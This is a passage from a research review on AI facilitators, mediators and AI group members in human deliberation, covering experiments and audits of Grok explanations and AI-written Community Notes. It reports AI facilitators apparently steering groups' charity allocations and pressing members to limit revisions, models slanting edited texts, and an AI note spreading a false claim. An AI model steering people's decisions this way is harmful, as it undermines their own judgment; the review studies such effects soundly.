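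The loss of interest depended heavily on people's attitudes toward AI. It grew by 0.13 for each point by which someone's concern about AI's risks exceeded the average. Among people who were average in other respects, someone two points more worried than average would show a loss of about 0.56, and someone two points less worried would show almost none. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no loss.

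This finding is compatible with the British participants' preference for AI statements because the two studies asked about different things. The British participants compared finished texts, while the Germans reacted to a description of a process they had not tried. Someone can dislike the idea of a machine summarizing a citizens' panel and still prefer its paragraph to a neighbor's. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience with AI might make people more supportive. They add that most people won't have had that experience when they decide whether to take part, so organizers can't count on it to solve the recruitment problem.

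Distrust could also change how much a draft influences the group. If people who worry about AI decline the invitation, the panel will consist mostly of people inclined to trust it, who may be less likely to challenge its draft. Approval would then be high partly because the likeliest critics were absent. If members instead learn about the AI only after joining, more skeptics will be present, and they may resist even a fair draft. Organizers could find out which is happening by asking about attitudes toward AI in the recruitment survey and comparing those who accept with those who decline.

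## Experiments with AI facilitators and AI members in live groups

Members of a Habermas Machine group never talk to one another. In groups that do talk, there may be no formal draft, but an AI facilitator's first recap can play much the same role. In it, the facilitator sets the members' positions side by side and often asks whether everyone could accept some version of them. Members can correct a bad recap within seconds, but a facilitator that posts every minute gets more chances to influence the group than a mediator that writes two rounds of statements.

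### Dividing money among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments from November 2025 in which 879 participants (counting 33 people who took part twice) divided a real $7,200 among nine charities. Groups of three considered three of the charities in each of three rounds. In every round, each member privately divided a budget, discussed it with the others by text for five minutes, then privately divided it again.

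The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 225 groups, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies against no facilitator. One facilitator summarized what members had said. The other, which the researchers call principles-based, was meant to speak only when it detected a problem, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement. The researchers told both not to introduce ideas of their own. Every group went through all three conditions of its experiment, in random order.

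To measure consensus, the researchers used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha and rescaled it to run from 0 to 100:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{disagreement about each charity}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}} \qquad \text{score} = \frac{3 \times 100\alpha + 100}{4}$$

Disagreement is the average squared difference between members' figures for the same charity. The chance level is the same average taken across all nine of the group's figures, regardless of charity. If two members want a 50/30/20 split and the third wants 40/30/30, alpha is 0.82 and the score is 87, close to the average score before discussion in the second experiment.

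Because the score is relative, a group can score 0 even when its members hardly disagree. This happens, for example, if each of three members gives 34 percent to a different charity and 33 percent to each of the other two. A few groups that favor nearly equal splits could therefore change the average a good deal. Parisi and colleagues also checked the standard deviation of members' allocations and found a similar pattern.

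A bigger problem is that the median score after discussion was already 100, the maximum, without a facilitator, so at least half of those discussions had no room for improvement. The average score rose by 7.1 points with no facilitator, 8.5 with the summarizing facilitator and 7.1 with the principles-based one. Neither facilitator made a statistically significant difference.

The payment rule may have contributed to this ceiling. Groups with higher scores had more say over where the money went, so members had a reason to agree on almost any split. The same incentive could have made them more willing to accept whichever split the facilitator had just stated.

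### Feeling included

Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, even though it didn't measurably increase agreement. When they explained why, they mentioned inclusion 196 times, saying for example that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard".

Other measures don't show more inclusion with a facilitator. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summarizing facilitator and 2.1 with the principles-based one. After each round, participants rated whether they had felt heard, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. Members also wrote slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present. The summarizing facilitator wrote 186 words per round, more than the three members combined. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote almost six times as much as its group.

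Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too harsh, because equal numbers of messages are only one kind of inclusion. A quiet member who makes one good point may benefit if the facilitator repeats it. To find out, researchers would need to check how well the recaps covered each member's opinion.

### A shift away from one charity

Facilitation seemed to change how groups divided the money. In the second experiment, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. The average charity received a third of a round's budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of that share. The consensus score couldn't show this change, since a group can agree as fully on 20 percent as on 26.

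In the first experiment, groups with Gemini gave unusually large amounts to an animal welfare charity. But that experiment had no groups without a facilitator, so the baseline has to come from the second experiment.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating what members said. When a facilitator restates an unusual split that one member mentioned, they suggest, the others treat it as a numerical anchor or as a more legitimate proposal than it was. In one transcript, a group had to divide money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had chosen 40/40/20 and another 50/50/0, while the third favored animals without giving figures. The facilitator, Gemini, repeated both splits, and the first member offered to move to 50/50. Gemini then proposed 50/50/0 and asked each member to confirm it, and all three did. This could be anchoring,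 or the members could have discovered that they all preferred to fund the animal charities.

GPT-5 mini went further in another transcript. It opened by proposing three splits, and two of the three members replied at some point by naming one of them. It later asked for changes of no more than about five points so that the group could "converge quickly". In effect, it had supplied a first draft and asked members to limit their revisions. The group still ran out of time without agreeing.

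The evidence for steering is weaker than the evidence on consensus. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose their sample size to detect changes in consensus, not in the money each charity received. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 chances to find a difference. Both shifts away from the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, which would survive a strict correction for 18 tests. But three members who have just agreed on a split aren't three independent observations, and counting them separately makes p-values too small. On average, only about 75 groups in each condition discussed any given charity.

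The evidence for the proposed mechanism comes from reading transcripts and counting common phrases, and the mechanism leaves two results unexplained. First, the researchers associate restating mainly with the summarizing facilitator, but the larger shift occurred with the principles-based one. Second, anchoring on unusual proposals could explain why one group's decision moved, but not why many groups moved in the same direction. If members' unusual proposals were too high as often as too low, the effects of repeating them would cancel out across groups. A consistent shift would require low proposals for that charity to be more common or more striking than high ones, or the facilitator to repeat them more readily.

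*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested a facilitator built on Gemini 3 Flash. A language model had refined the facilitator's rules using transcripts and feedback from earlier groups. The 154 groups that used it reported less friction than the earlier groups, whose facilitators had followed hand-written instructions, and the new facilitator used 29 percent fewer words. A facilitator that says less might also anchor people less, but the study didn't look for steering. In the task where groups had to choose a charity together, the outcome measure was whether they agreed, so a lean toward one charity would have gone unnoticed.

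### When members know different facts

Everyone in the charity experiments had the same information. Psychologists study the opposite situation with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member knows only some of the facts and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave such a task to 281 groups of five in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026). Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Eldoron had 6 more good facts than bad ones, Myloria had 2 more and Cragnio had equal numbers, but every member's own briefing made Myloria look best. Some groups had no facilitator and some saw a single reminder to share information. Others had a facilitator, either another participant or GPT-4o, whose job was to hear from everyone and track pros and cons. Neither kind of facilitator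 had seen the facts.

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39 percent of groups without a facilitator. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68 percent of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25 percent. Some participants said this encouraged them to share, and others felt singled out.

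Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator didn't make better decisions. Of these groups, 23 percent chose Eldoron, compared with 31 percent of those without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be chance. Missing facts only partly explain the poor choices. In 63 percent of the GPT-4o groups, the facts members mentioned favored Eldoron, yet most of those groups chose another city. In a statistical model of the choice between Eldoron and Myloria, facts about Myloria, everyone's early favorite, had almost twice the weight of facts about Eldoron.

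The numerical anchors that de Wilde and colleagues studied also seemed to work by changing early preferences. Members of the Microsoft groups had formed their preferences from their briefings before anyone spoke, so a facilitator that only collected arguments may have come too late to change them.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with GPT-5. In the experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. The share of groups that agreed unanimously on the right candidate was 32.6 percent without a facilitator and 56.5 percent with one, whether it addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately. The facilitator spoke only when a model judged that it would help, and it could argue for an alternative when members seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

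The newer model and the better timing may explain the improvement, but the task was also different. The Microsoft groups all began with the same wrong favorite, whereas here each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups began with the kind of disagreement that protected people from framing in Druckman and Nelson's experiment.

The studies also scored groups differently. Alsobay and colleagues counted the majority's choice, while Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain could have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already had the right answer. Groups with private facilitators mentioned only slightly more private facts about the best candidate than groups without a facilitator (1.9 compared with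 1.7), yet they did just as well as groups with a shared facilitator.

Persuading the last dissenter is useful when the majority is right. On a question with no right answer, the same push toward unanimity could suppress a minority view, and there would be no accuracy score to show the harm.

### AI members in a naming game

In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), an AI agent joined pairs of people as a member of their discussions. The agent tended to affirm and negotiate, which inflated the dominant opinion. People with flexible views had to follow the agent's contributions while trying not to feel outnumbered. Those with stronger preferences said they slacked off less, which is another reason to have members settle their own opinions first.

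Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied how many of the 24 members in each group were AI. The AI members were copies of the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and the human members were recruited from universities in China. For 40 rounds, members worked in randomly changing pairs. The two members of a pair each wrote one English sentence describing the same abstract shape made of puzzle pieces, then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score. The human participants earned more when the sentences were more similar. They knew that a partner might be an AI but not which partners were.

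Consensus strength is the average cosine similarity of the sentences in the last round, adjusted for differences in individual style.

| AI members out of 24 | Share of group | Consensus strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.695 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.751 |
| 8 | 33.3% | 0.534 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.594 |
| 18 | 75% | 0.725 |

Agreement was higher in groups with a few AI members and lower in groups where AI made up a third or half of the members. Chen and colleagues explain this by who adapts to whom. With three AI members, the AI seemed to move toward the people's language. With eight or more AI members, people moved toward the AI's language more than the reverse. The copies of Qwen also started with similar sentences and changed them less than people did, so people had a fairly stable set of sentences to move toward.

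The table is weaker evidence than it appears, because there was only one group at each share and everyone described the same shape. One vivid comparison that spread early could have raised a group's score by itself. The statistical tests use variation among the members of these groups, so they can't rule this out. The score in the last row also partly reflects the AI agreeing with itself. Of the 276 possible pairs in a group with 18 AI members, 153 consist of two AI members and only 15 of two people.

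### Whose words, and whose ideas

Chen and colleagues measured the influence of AI members in groups where they made up a third of the membership. The researchers took the words that survived to the end and counted who had used them in the first three rounds after each one appeared. They then adjusted for the number of AI and human members, so that 50 percent would mean equal influence per member. The AI members' adjusted share was 60.7 percent, which means that an AI member contributed about one and a half times as much as a person. If every word had the same score, the AI members would have made about 44 percent of those early uses, well above their one-third share of the membership.

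It took a larger share of AI members to change a group's ideas than to change its wording. The researchers also sorted the descriptions into clusters with similar meanings and calculated the AI members' contribution in the same way. It was about 36 percent in the group that was one-third AI, below equal influence, but 100 percent in the group that was three-quarters AI. A group could therefore adopt much of the AI's vocabulary while people still supplied most of the ideas, which a measure of similar wording would miss.

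The content of the descriptions also changed. The group with three AI members settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and the group with 18 on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The average score for how far a description likened the shape to something real, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.05. Group statements might change in a similar way, with a resident's story about a flooded basement becoming a sentence about "infrastructure resilience". This is speculation, but a study of real drafts could test it by checking which concrete details remain.

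The game also provides some evidence on whether people resist a proposal because of who made it, which the formal models leave out. When participants were later shown some of their earlier exchanges, they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. They were more willing if it was close to the group's usual wording. In the group with 18 AI members, the reluctance disappeared, although people there agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three AI members. The group with 18 had only six people, so this only hints that people can adopt wording they don't much like once most of those around them use it.

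Naming a shape is very different from settling a policy. Any description works if everyone uses it, and nobody is worse off if the group says "triangle" instead of "rabbit". The participants' pay depended on matching their partners, so it usually made sense to give up their own wording. But a resident who opposes a new park has a reason to hold out, can argue with the others, and may have to live with the result. The game also had no common first draft, because people and AI members all wrote their first sentences at the same time.

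But wording from an AI can spread outside such games. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either empathic or formal. The difference carried over into the participants' language in a later face-to-face interview with another person. A panel member who has used an assistant might therefore bring some of its language into a discussion where no AI is present. That could make it harder to tell which phrases in a group statement the members came up with themselves.

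### Anchoring, homogenization or neither

The charity study comes closest to showing anchoring. If the shift away from the Global Fund for Women holds up, it is evidence of steering, and anchoring on restated splits is one possible cause. To test that cause, researchers could randomly choose which of two members' splits the facilitator restates, then compare the groups' final allocations. The same data would also let them calculate an anchoring index for the recap.

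The naming game is more relevant to homogenization, because its AI members had a shared source and people moved toward their language. But it had only five groups, one at each share of AI members, so it does not show whether separate groups became more alike. Without AI members, one group might settle on a rabbit and another on a dancer. Homogenization would mean that groups with many AI members kept settling on triangles and squares instead.

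The hidden-profile experiments show neither effect. Their facilitators weren't given the right answer or a position to defend. If more groups chose the same option, it might be because they found the best one. The Microsoft result suggests that a starting opinion can persist through a discussion, but that opinion came from the members' briefings, and the researchers didn't vary which city the briefings favored.

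Researchers might still be able to use the charity data to study homogenization, by checking whether the final shares given to a charity varied less across groups with a facilitator than across groups without one. An average shift of 5.5 points could occur whether or not the variation was smaller.

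## Tests of the models that write the drafts

If facilitators did steer groups away from one charity, the slant may have started in the text the model wrote. Researchers can look for this kind of slant without recruiting a group, by giving a model a set of opinions and examining what it writes. These tests don't show whether group members would correct a slanted draft, go along with it, or react against it.

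### How well summaries cover minority views

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested whether machine-written summaries represent people's opinions. They collected 3,000 opinions in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and refugee policy. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion and judged how well a summary represented it, and whether the summary was informative, neutral and suitable for policymakers.

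The researchers used these judgments to train a small model, the judge, to predict how a person would rate a summary. The judge takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and gives scores from 0 to 1. The researchers had 18 models summarize between 10 and 300 opinions at a time, and the judge scored each summary against every opinion used to write it. GPT-5 mini had the highest average score, 0.62, and the very small Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest, 0.55.

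The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human judgments that were not in its training data, at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for the best general-purpose model in the same test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was only about 0.20. Some of the mismatch is probably due to the human judgments, which are subjective and each came from a single person.

To study minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI had changed people's lives. Writers who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the country counted as the minority, and those who weren't sure did not. Every model's summaries represented the minority less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance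 is not a good explanation. In an analysis of all ten questions, the gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for a random split.

These gaps are larger than they look. To combine ratings with comparisons between summaries, the researchers stretched the scale, so the five-point rating scale covers only half of the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about 0.6 rating points, and a gap of 0.02 is a little under 0.2. The tariff gap is also about as large as the difference between the best and worst models' average scores.

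The study defines a minority in two ways, one of which is self-report, and the two resulting groups overlap by less than 10 percent. A low overlap is plausible, because people who feel outnumbered may hold a common opinion, and people with a rare opinion may assume that most others share it. A model could therefore do better for one group and still fail many people in the other.

The random split also can't rule out that the judge gives low scores to unusual or oddly worded opinions whatever the summary contains. Its scores would then show a gap even if the summaries were even-handed. Asking the people in the minority, instead of the judge, to rate the summaries would settle this.

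The gap isn't necessarily unfair, even if it is real. The researchers asked for an overall summary, and a short text that gives each view space in proportion to its support will treat rare views more briefly. The Habermas Machine's initial statements gave minorities about their proportional weight, which is compatible with the gap here, because a statement can take a fair position between yes and no even if some people wouldn't find their own opinion in it.

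The two studies also differ in scale. One dissenter in a group of five supplies about a fifth of what the model reads, which is harder to overlook than one opinion in a thousand. But average scores in Zhu and colleagues' tests rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then leveled off, so small groups don't automatically get better summaries. That average combines all four qualities, though, and doesn't score the treatment of minority views separately.

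### Whether the order of opinions matters

A model might give more weight to the opinions it reads first. In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues list this order bias among the problems they identified. However, their appendix reports that they tested two models for it and found no consistent pattern. The line in the introduction may be left over from an earlier version.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless cite the study as showing that summaries have a "sensitivity to input ordering". Pei and Pentland also co-wrote the original study, but its test results are better evidence than a later description of them. The study doesn't support a claim of order bias, and two models are too few to show that order is harmless.

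Other tests have found order effects. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, assembled 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, each with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each set with the articles in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. Ma measured how similar in meaning each summary was to each article, using embeddings of the words in context.

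The summary resembled an article more when that article came first, whatever its stance. Similarity scores were 0.02 to 0.04 higher for articles in first place than for those in second or third, which did not detectably differ from each other. Position accounted for about 4 to 7 percent of the variation in the scores. It had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or of whether the articles supported the summary's claims. This is evidence of a modest lean in content toward the first article, though a summary can resemble an article more closely without taking its side.

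Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, found a related effect with older models. They summarized tweets from three communities that use different varieties of English, and changed which community's tweets came first. The order significantly changed how fairly the summaries represented the communities but not the quality of the text, so a reader who saw only one summary would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

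Members' opinions are much shorter than news articles, so the effect could be smaller in an AI mediator. If it does occur, a platform that lists opinions in the order they arrive would favor the fastest writers. Shuffling the opinions would remove that consistent advantage, but someone's opinion would still come first in each group. A mediator could instead write several drafts, each with the opinions in a different order. These would be counterfactual drafts in the strict sense, because they would all be based on identical opinions. If the drafts differed greatly, the organizers would know not to rely on any one of them.

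The order in which a model reads two drafts can also affect which one it picks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries twice, with the order swapped the second time. When the models had to pick a winner, they sometimes chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. This happened in 24 percent of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and up to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, while choosing at random would give 50 percent. Many of the pairs may have been close in quality, but a mediator that used such a model to predict which of two drafts a member would prefer could end up choosing by position. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem because its reward model scores each candidate separately.

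### Edits that lean one way

A draft can cover everyone's opinion and still shift all of them in one direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested for this in May 2026 by giving nine models short human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The models either turned an argument into a social media post or improved an existing post, and the researchers instructed them to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Eight of the models had downloadable weights, including fairly small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The ninth was GPT-5.6 Luna.

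The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), using classifiers that compare its embedding with those of texts people had labeled. They defined bias as the score after editing minus the score before. Their main analysis included only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, since few people would post a text that contradicted them. Bias in that analysis is therefore a change in how strongly the text took that side.

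All nine models introduced directional biases, although the shift was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, so using several might not produce much variety in the drafts. When improving posts, Gemma 3 12B shifted them toward "in favor" on five of six topics (abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump) and toward "against" on atheism.

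A model that makes posts more favorable to both Clinton and Trump doesn't have a simple partisan lean. Perhaps polishing a text tends to make its tone more positive, and the classifiers count a positive tone as support. If so, which way a panel's draft leans could depend on how the organizers word the question. A draft on whether to build a new park might favor building it, while a draft on whether to leave the land alone might favor leaving it. The result for atheism doesn't fit this explanation, which the researchers didn't test.

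A model's stated opinion only roughly predicts the bias its edits introduce. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was 0.41. On atheism, models expressed a favorable view but edited posts to be less favorable. An organizer who chose a model as mediator because it gave balanced answers about politics could still get slanted drafts.

Instructions can change the slant too. When the researchers added increasingly conservative viewpoints to the instructions, the shift in favor of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. They also traced a slant in X's live "Explain this post" feature to one line in its instructions.

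### How small edits add up

Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked what happens if a language model keeps editing the messages people exchange. In their model of a social network, each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, people form a new opinion by averaging their original one with the edited posts they read, without seeing the writers' actual opinions. The weight they give their original opinion is their stubbornness, $s$.

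In the simplest version, the editor moves every opinion a fraction $p$ of the way toward a fixed point $\nu$, the opinion it treats as neutral:

$$\text{edited post} = (1-p) \times \text{opinion} + p\,\nu$$

Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, slightly against, and the editor moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.80. The posts then average 0.44. If everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3 and people's influence on each other is balanced, the average opinion after one round is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.44, or 0.428. People write their next posts from their updated opinions, and the editor moves those posts toward 0.80 too.

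| Round | Average opinion | Average edited post |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 0.457 | 0.491 |
| Long run | 0.476 | 0.508 |

Without the editor, the average opinion would have stayed at 0.40. The editor's first pass moves the posts by 0.04, but opinions eventually move by almost 0.08. In the long run, the average post is slightly in favor while the average person is still slightly against, so anyone who judged public opinion from the posts would get the majority wrong.

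For this simple case, Tsirtsis and colleagues proved a general formula:

$$\text{long-run shift} = \frac{1-s}{s + (1-s)\,p} \times \text{shift from the first edit}$$

The fraction is about 1.9 in the example. If people are less stubborn, with $s$ at 0.1, the fraction rises to 4.7 and the average opinion ends at 0.59. When $s$ is 0.5, the fraction is 0.9, so opinions move by less than the first edit did. The average opinion cannot pass the editor's neutral point, because the pull disappears there.

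The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the edits Gemma had actually made. In some of these, 60 percent of users had the model edit their posts. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average shift from a first edit, though a ratio like this can be high partly because the first shift was small. The effect was strongest when the population was almost evenly divided and the model favored the smaller side.

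A civic panel has far fewer rounds than a social network. A group that reads one draft and one revision is closer to the second round in the table, when opinions have moved about 60 percent of the way to their final positions. The comparison is loose, because an AI mediator writes one text for everybody instead of editing each person's messages. In the model, people respond to an edited post exactly as they would to the writer's real opinion, so any distrust of AI is left out.

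The slant measured in this study is uncertain because it relies on classifiers rather than readers. Röttger and colleagues used human readers and found that AI paragraphs made writers seem more extreme. Exaggerating both sides equally would not change the average position, but the edits in this study did. A mediator could both make members seem further apart and favor one side.

### Simulated members who agree too easily

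An AI mediator could use language models to simulate a group's members and predict their reactions. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested how closely such simulated groups match real ones.

The human groups had discussed the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right choice is the cards showing a vowel or an odd number. Shao replaced each participant in 100 of these groups with an AI agent that started from the answer the participant had given before the discussion. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode.

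Across all 100 groups, only 24 percent of the human ones ended in full agreement. That figure is misleadingly low because about a fifth of participants never posted anything, and the data carry forward their last recorded answer. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, 51 percent of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85 percent of the simulated groups in chat mode and 96 percent in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a different correction, using only answers people had actually submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

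When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, so that the agents were less likely to recognize the puzzle, the reasoning agents still agreed in 99 percent of groups, but in 74 percent of all groups they agreed on a wrong answer.

Much of the agreement in reasoning mode didn't depend on discussion. When Shao kept the agents from seeing each other's messages on the original puzzle, 91 percent of the reasoning groups still ended with identical answers, compared with 31 percent in chat mode. Each reasoning agent had apparently worked out the same solution alone. Only 17 percent of the reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout the discussion. Telling chat agents to stay in their roles lowered full agreement from 99 to 82 percent, but reminding them of their starting answer every turn didn't lower it further.

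These results are a reason for caution about simulations of mediation, such as the one with artificial lawmakers. If one model plays all the members, they may agree partly because they share that model. A mediator that tests its drafts on simulated members has the same problem. The simulated members might all accept a draft that a real dissenter would reject, or the mediator might treat an unresolved objection as resolved and leave it out of the revision.

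Shao's results apply less to the Habermas Machine, because its reward model learned from real people's rankings and doesn't simulate a discussion. Shao's experiment doesn't test that kind of prediction.

The opposite error may occur on questions of value. Shao repeated the exercise with five classroom groups in Japan, 20 people in all, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The simulated members changed their opinions less than the real ones did. Most questions that come before a civic panel are more like this one than like a logic puzzle, and a mediator that overestimated resistance might discard a compromise that members would have accepted. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that developers can't correct the predictions by lowering expected agreement by a fixed amount. They would have to compare the predictions with real members' reactions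 to questions of the same kind.

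## Reports from systems already in use

Outside the laboratory, people already rate, revise and vote on text that a language model wrote. These cases involve real decisions and often far more people than an experiment could recruit, but hardly anyone has given a comparable group a different text. If a council passes a machine-drafted bill, the vote doesn't show whether the council would also have passed a quite different one. None of these cases can therefore demonstrate anchoring, though some have left records that would allow a comparison.

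### Grok's explanations of posts

The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the language model Grok adds context to a user's post. X writes the instructions, Grok writes the explanation, and readers can't edit it. The feature is used in public discussion, where there is no joint decision for the explanation to influence.

Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the feature with 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, each from a different account. They inserted each post's address into X's published prompt template and sent the prompt to Grok 4.1 Fast. They collected five replies per post, each containing three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 labeled the claims by stance.

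When the post was pro-choice, 35 percent of the claims supported its stance and 10 percent opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most claims supported its stance and 4 percent opposed it. A claim was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points.

That gap could partly reflect the posts. If the pro-life posts happened to contain more statements that a search could confirm, even a neutral explainer would have supported them more often. To avoid this problem, the researchers then kept the posts the same and changed the instructions, leaving out one of the four guidelines in X's template at a time. The third is to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge "mainstream narratives" ("based" is approving slang for saying what one thinks regardless of others). Including it widened the gap in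 support by about 20 points. Without it, Grok showed no statistically significant lean either way.

The two versions of each explanation are like a draft and a counterfactual draft. But the audit recreated the feature through the developer interface and had no readers, so it didn't measure whether the explanations changed anyone's opinion. If X edits that guideline, researchers could compare how users respond to similar posts before and after the change, although news from the same week might also affect the responses.

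### Community Notes written by AI

X also runs Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the scoring method, which predicts each rating as

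$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous this rater is, and $f_u f_n$ is how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. What remains, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score. Suppose raters fall into two camps with viewpoints of −1 and 1, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.4 for everyone. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the viewpoint term absorbs the split and the note scores only 0.1. A note that both camps rate 0.8 scores 0.4. (The real method also pulls scores toward zero when there are few ratings.)

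X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Contributors can rate an AI's note or propose a rival one, but they can't edit it. Over the next seven months, X displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human ones, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The two sets of notes covered different posts, however, because AI writers work from posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post.

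Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes on the same posts and got the opposite result. From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran their own AI writer, which used Grok 4 Fast for research and GPT-5 mini for writing. X displayed 13 percent of the AI writer's 1,614 notes and 18 percent of the human notes. But on posts with both kinds, about two-thirds of the human notes came first, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI's. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18).

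An early note has an advantage even without anchoring, because more people see it. Anchoring could add to this advantage. As Li and Bakker point out, someone may judge one note after learning from another, and the data don't record which note a rater saw first.

AI writers have since become faster. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program at X's parent company, report that their own system, the Community Writer, produced 52 percent of the notes X displayed in June 2026. When someone else also proposed a note that month, the Community Writer's came first 60 percent of the time. The publication Indicator found similar concentration in early May, when eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes.

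On 42 percent of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI's note, found it helpful and decided not to write their own. It could also mean that no contributor would have noticed the post, in which case the AI supplied a note that would otherwise not exist. Or the finished note may have discouraged someone who had a different point to make. The R Street Institute found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March, so AI had not displaced them overall by then. But the total could have stayed steady even if people moved away from posts where AI wrote a note first.

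A note can also have an effect before anyone has approved it. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI account's note about the "No Kings" protests. The note contained a false claim, which spread through screenshots before raters had finished evaluating the note.

### Whether the notes are becoming more alike

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, warned in 2025 that AI-written notes could converge on a "single, bland, 'optimally inoffensive' style". They expected this from any model trained only to maximize its predicted score, and suggested also rewarding notes with an unusual style or a different framing of the issue.

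The Community Writer selects heavily for what raters have liked before. It uses two versions of Grok, one trained on past notes and ratings. Each writes up to three candidates, and the system keeps the one that another model predicts people will like best. Other components then reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, including drafts that resemble recent failures. After publication, the system can delete a note based on as few as three ratings. The 2025 paper warned about this kind of pressure, but this design doesn't establish that the notes have become more alike.

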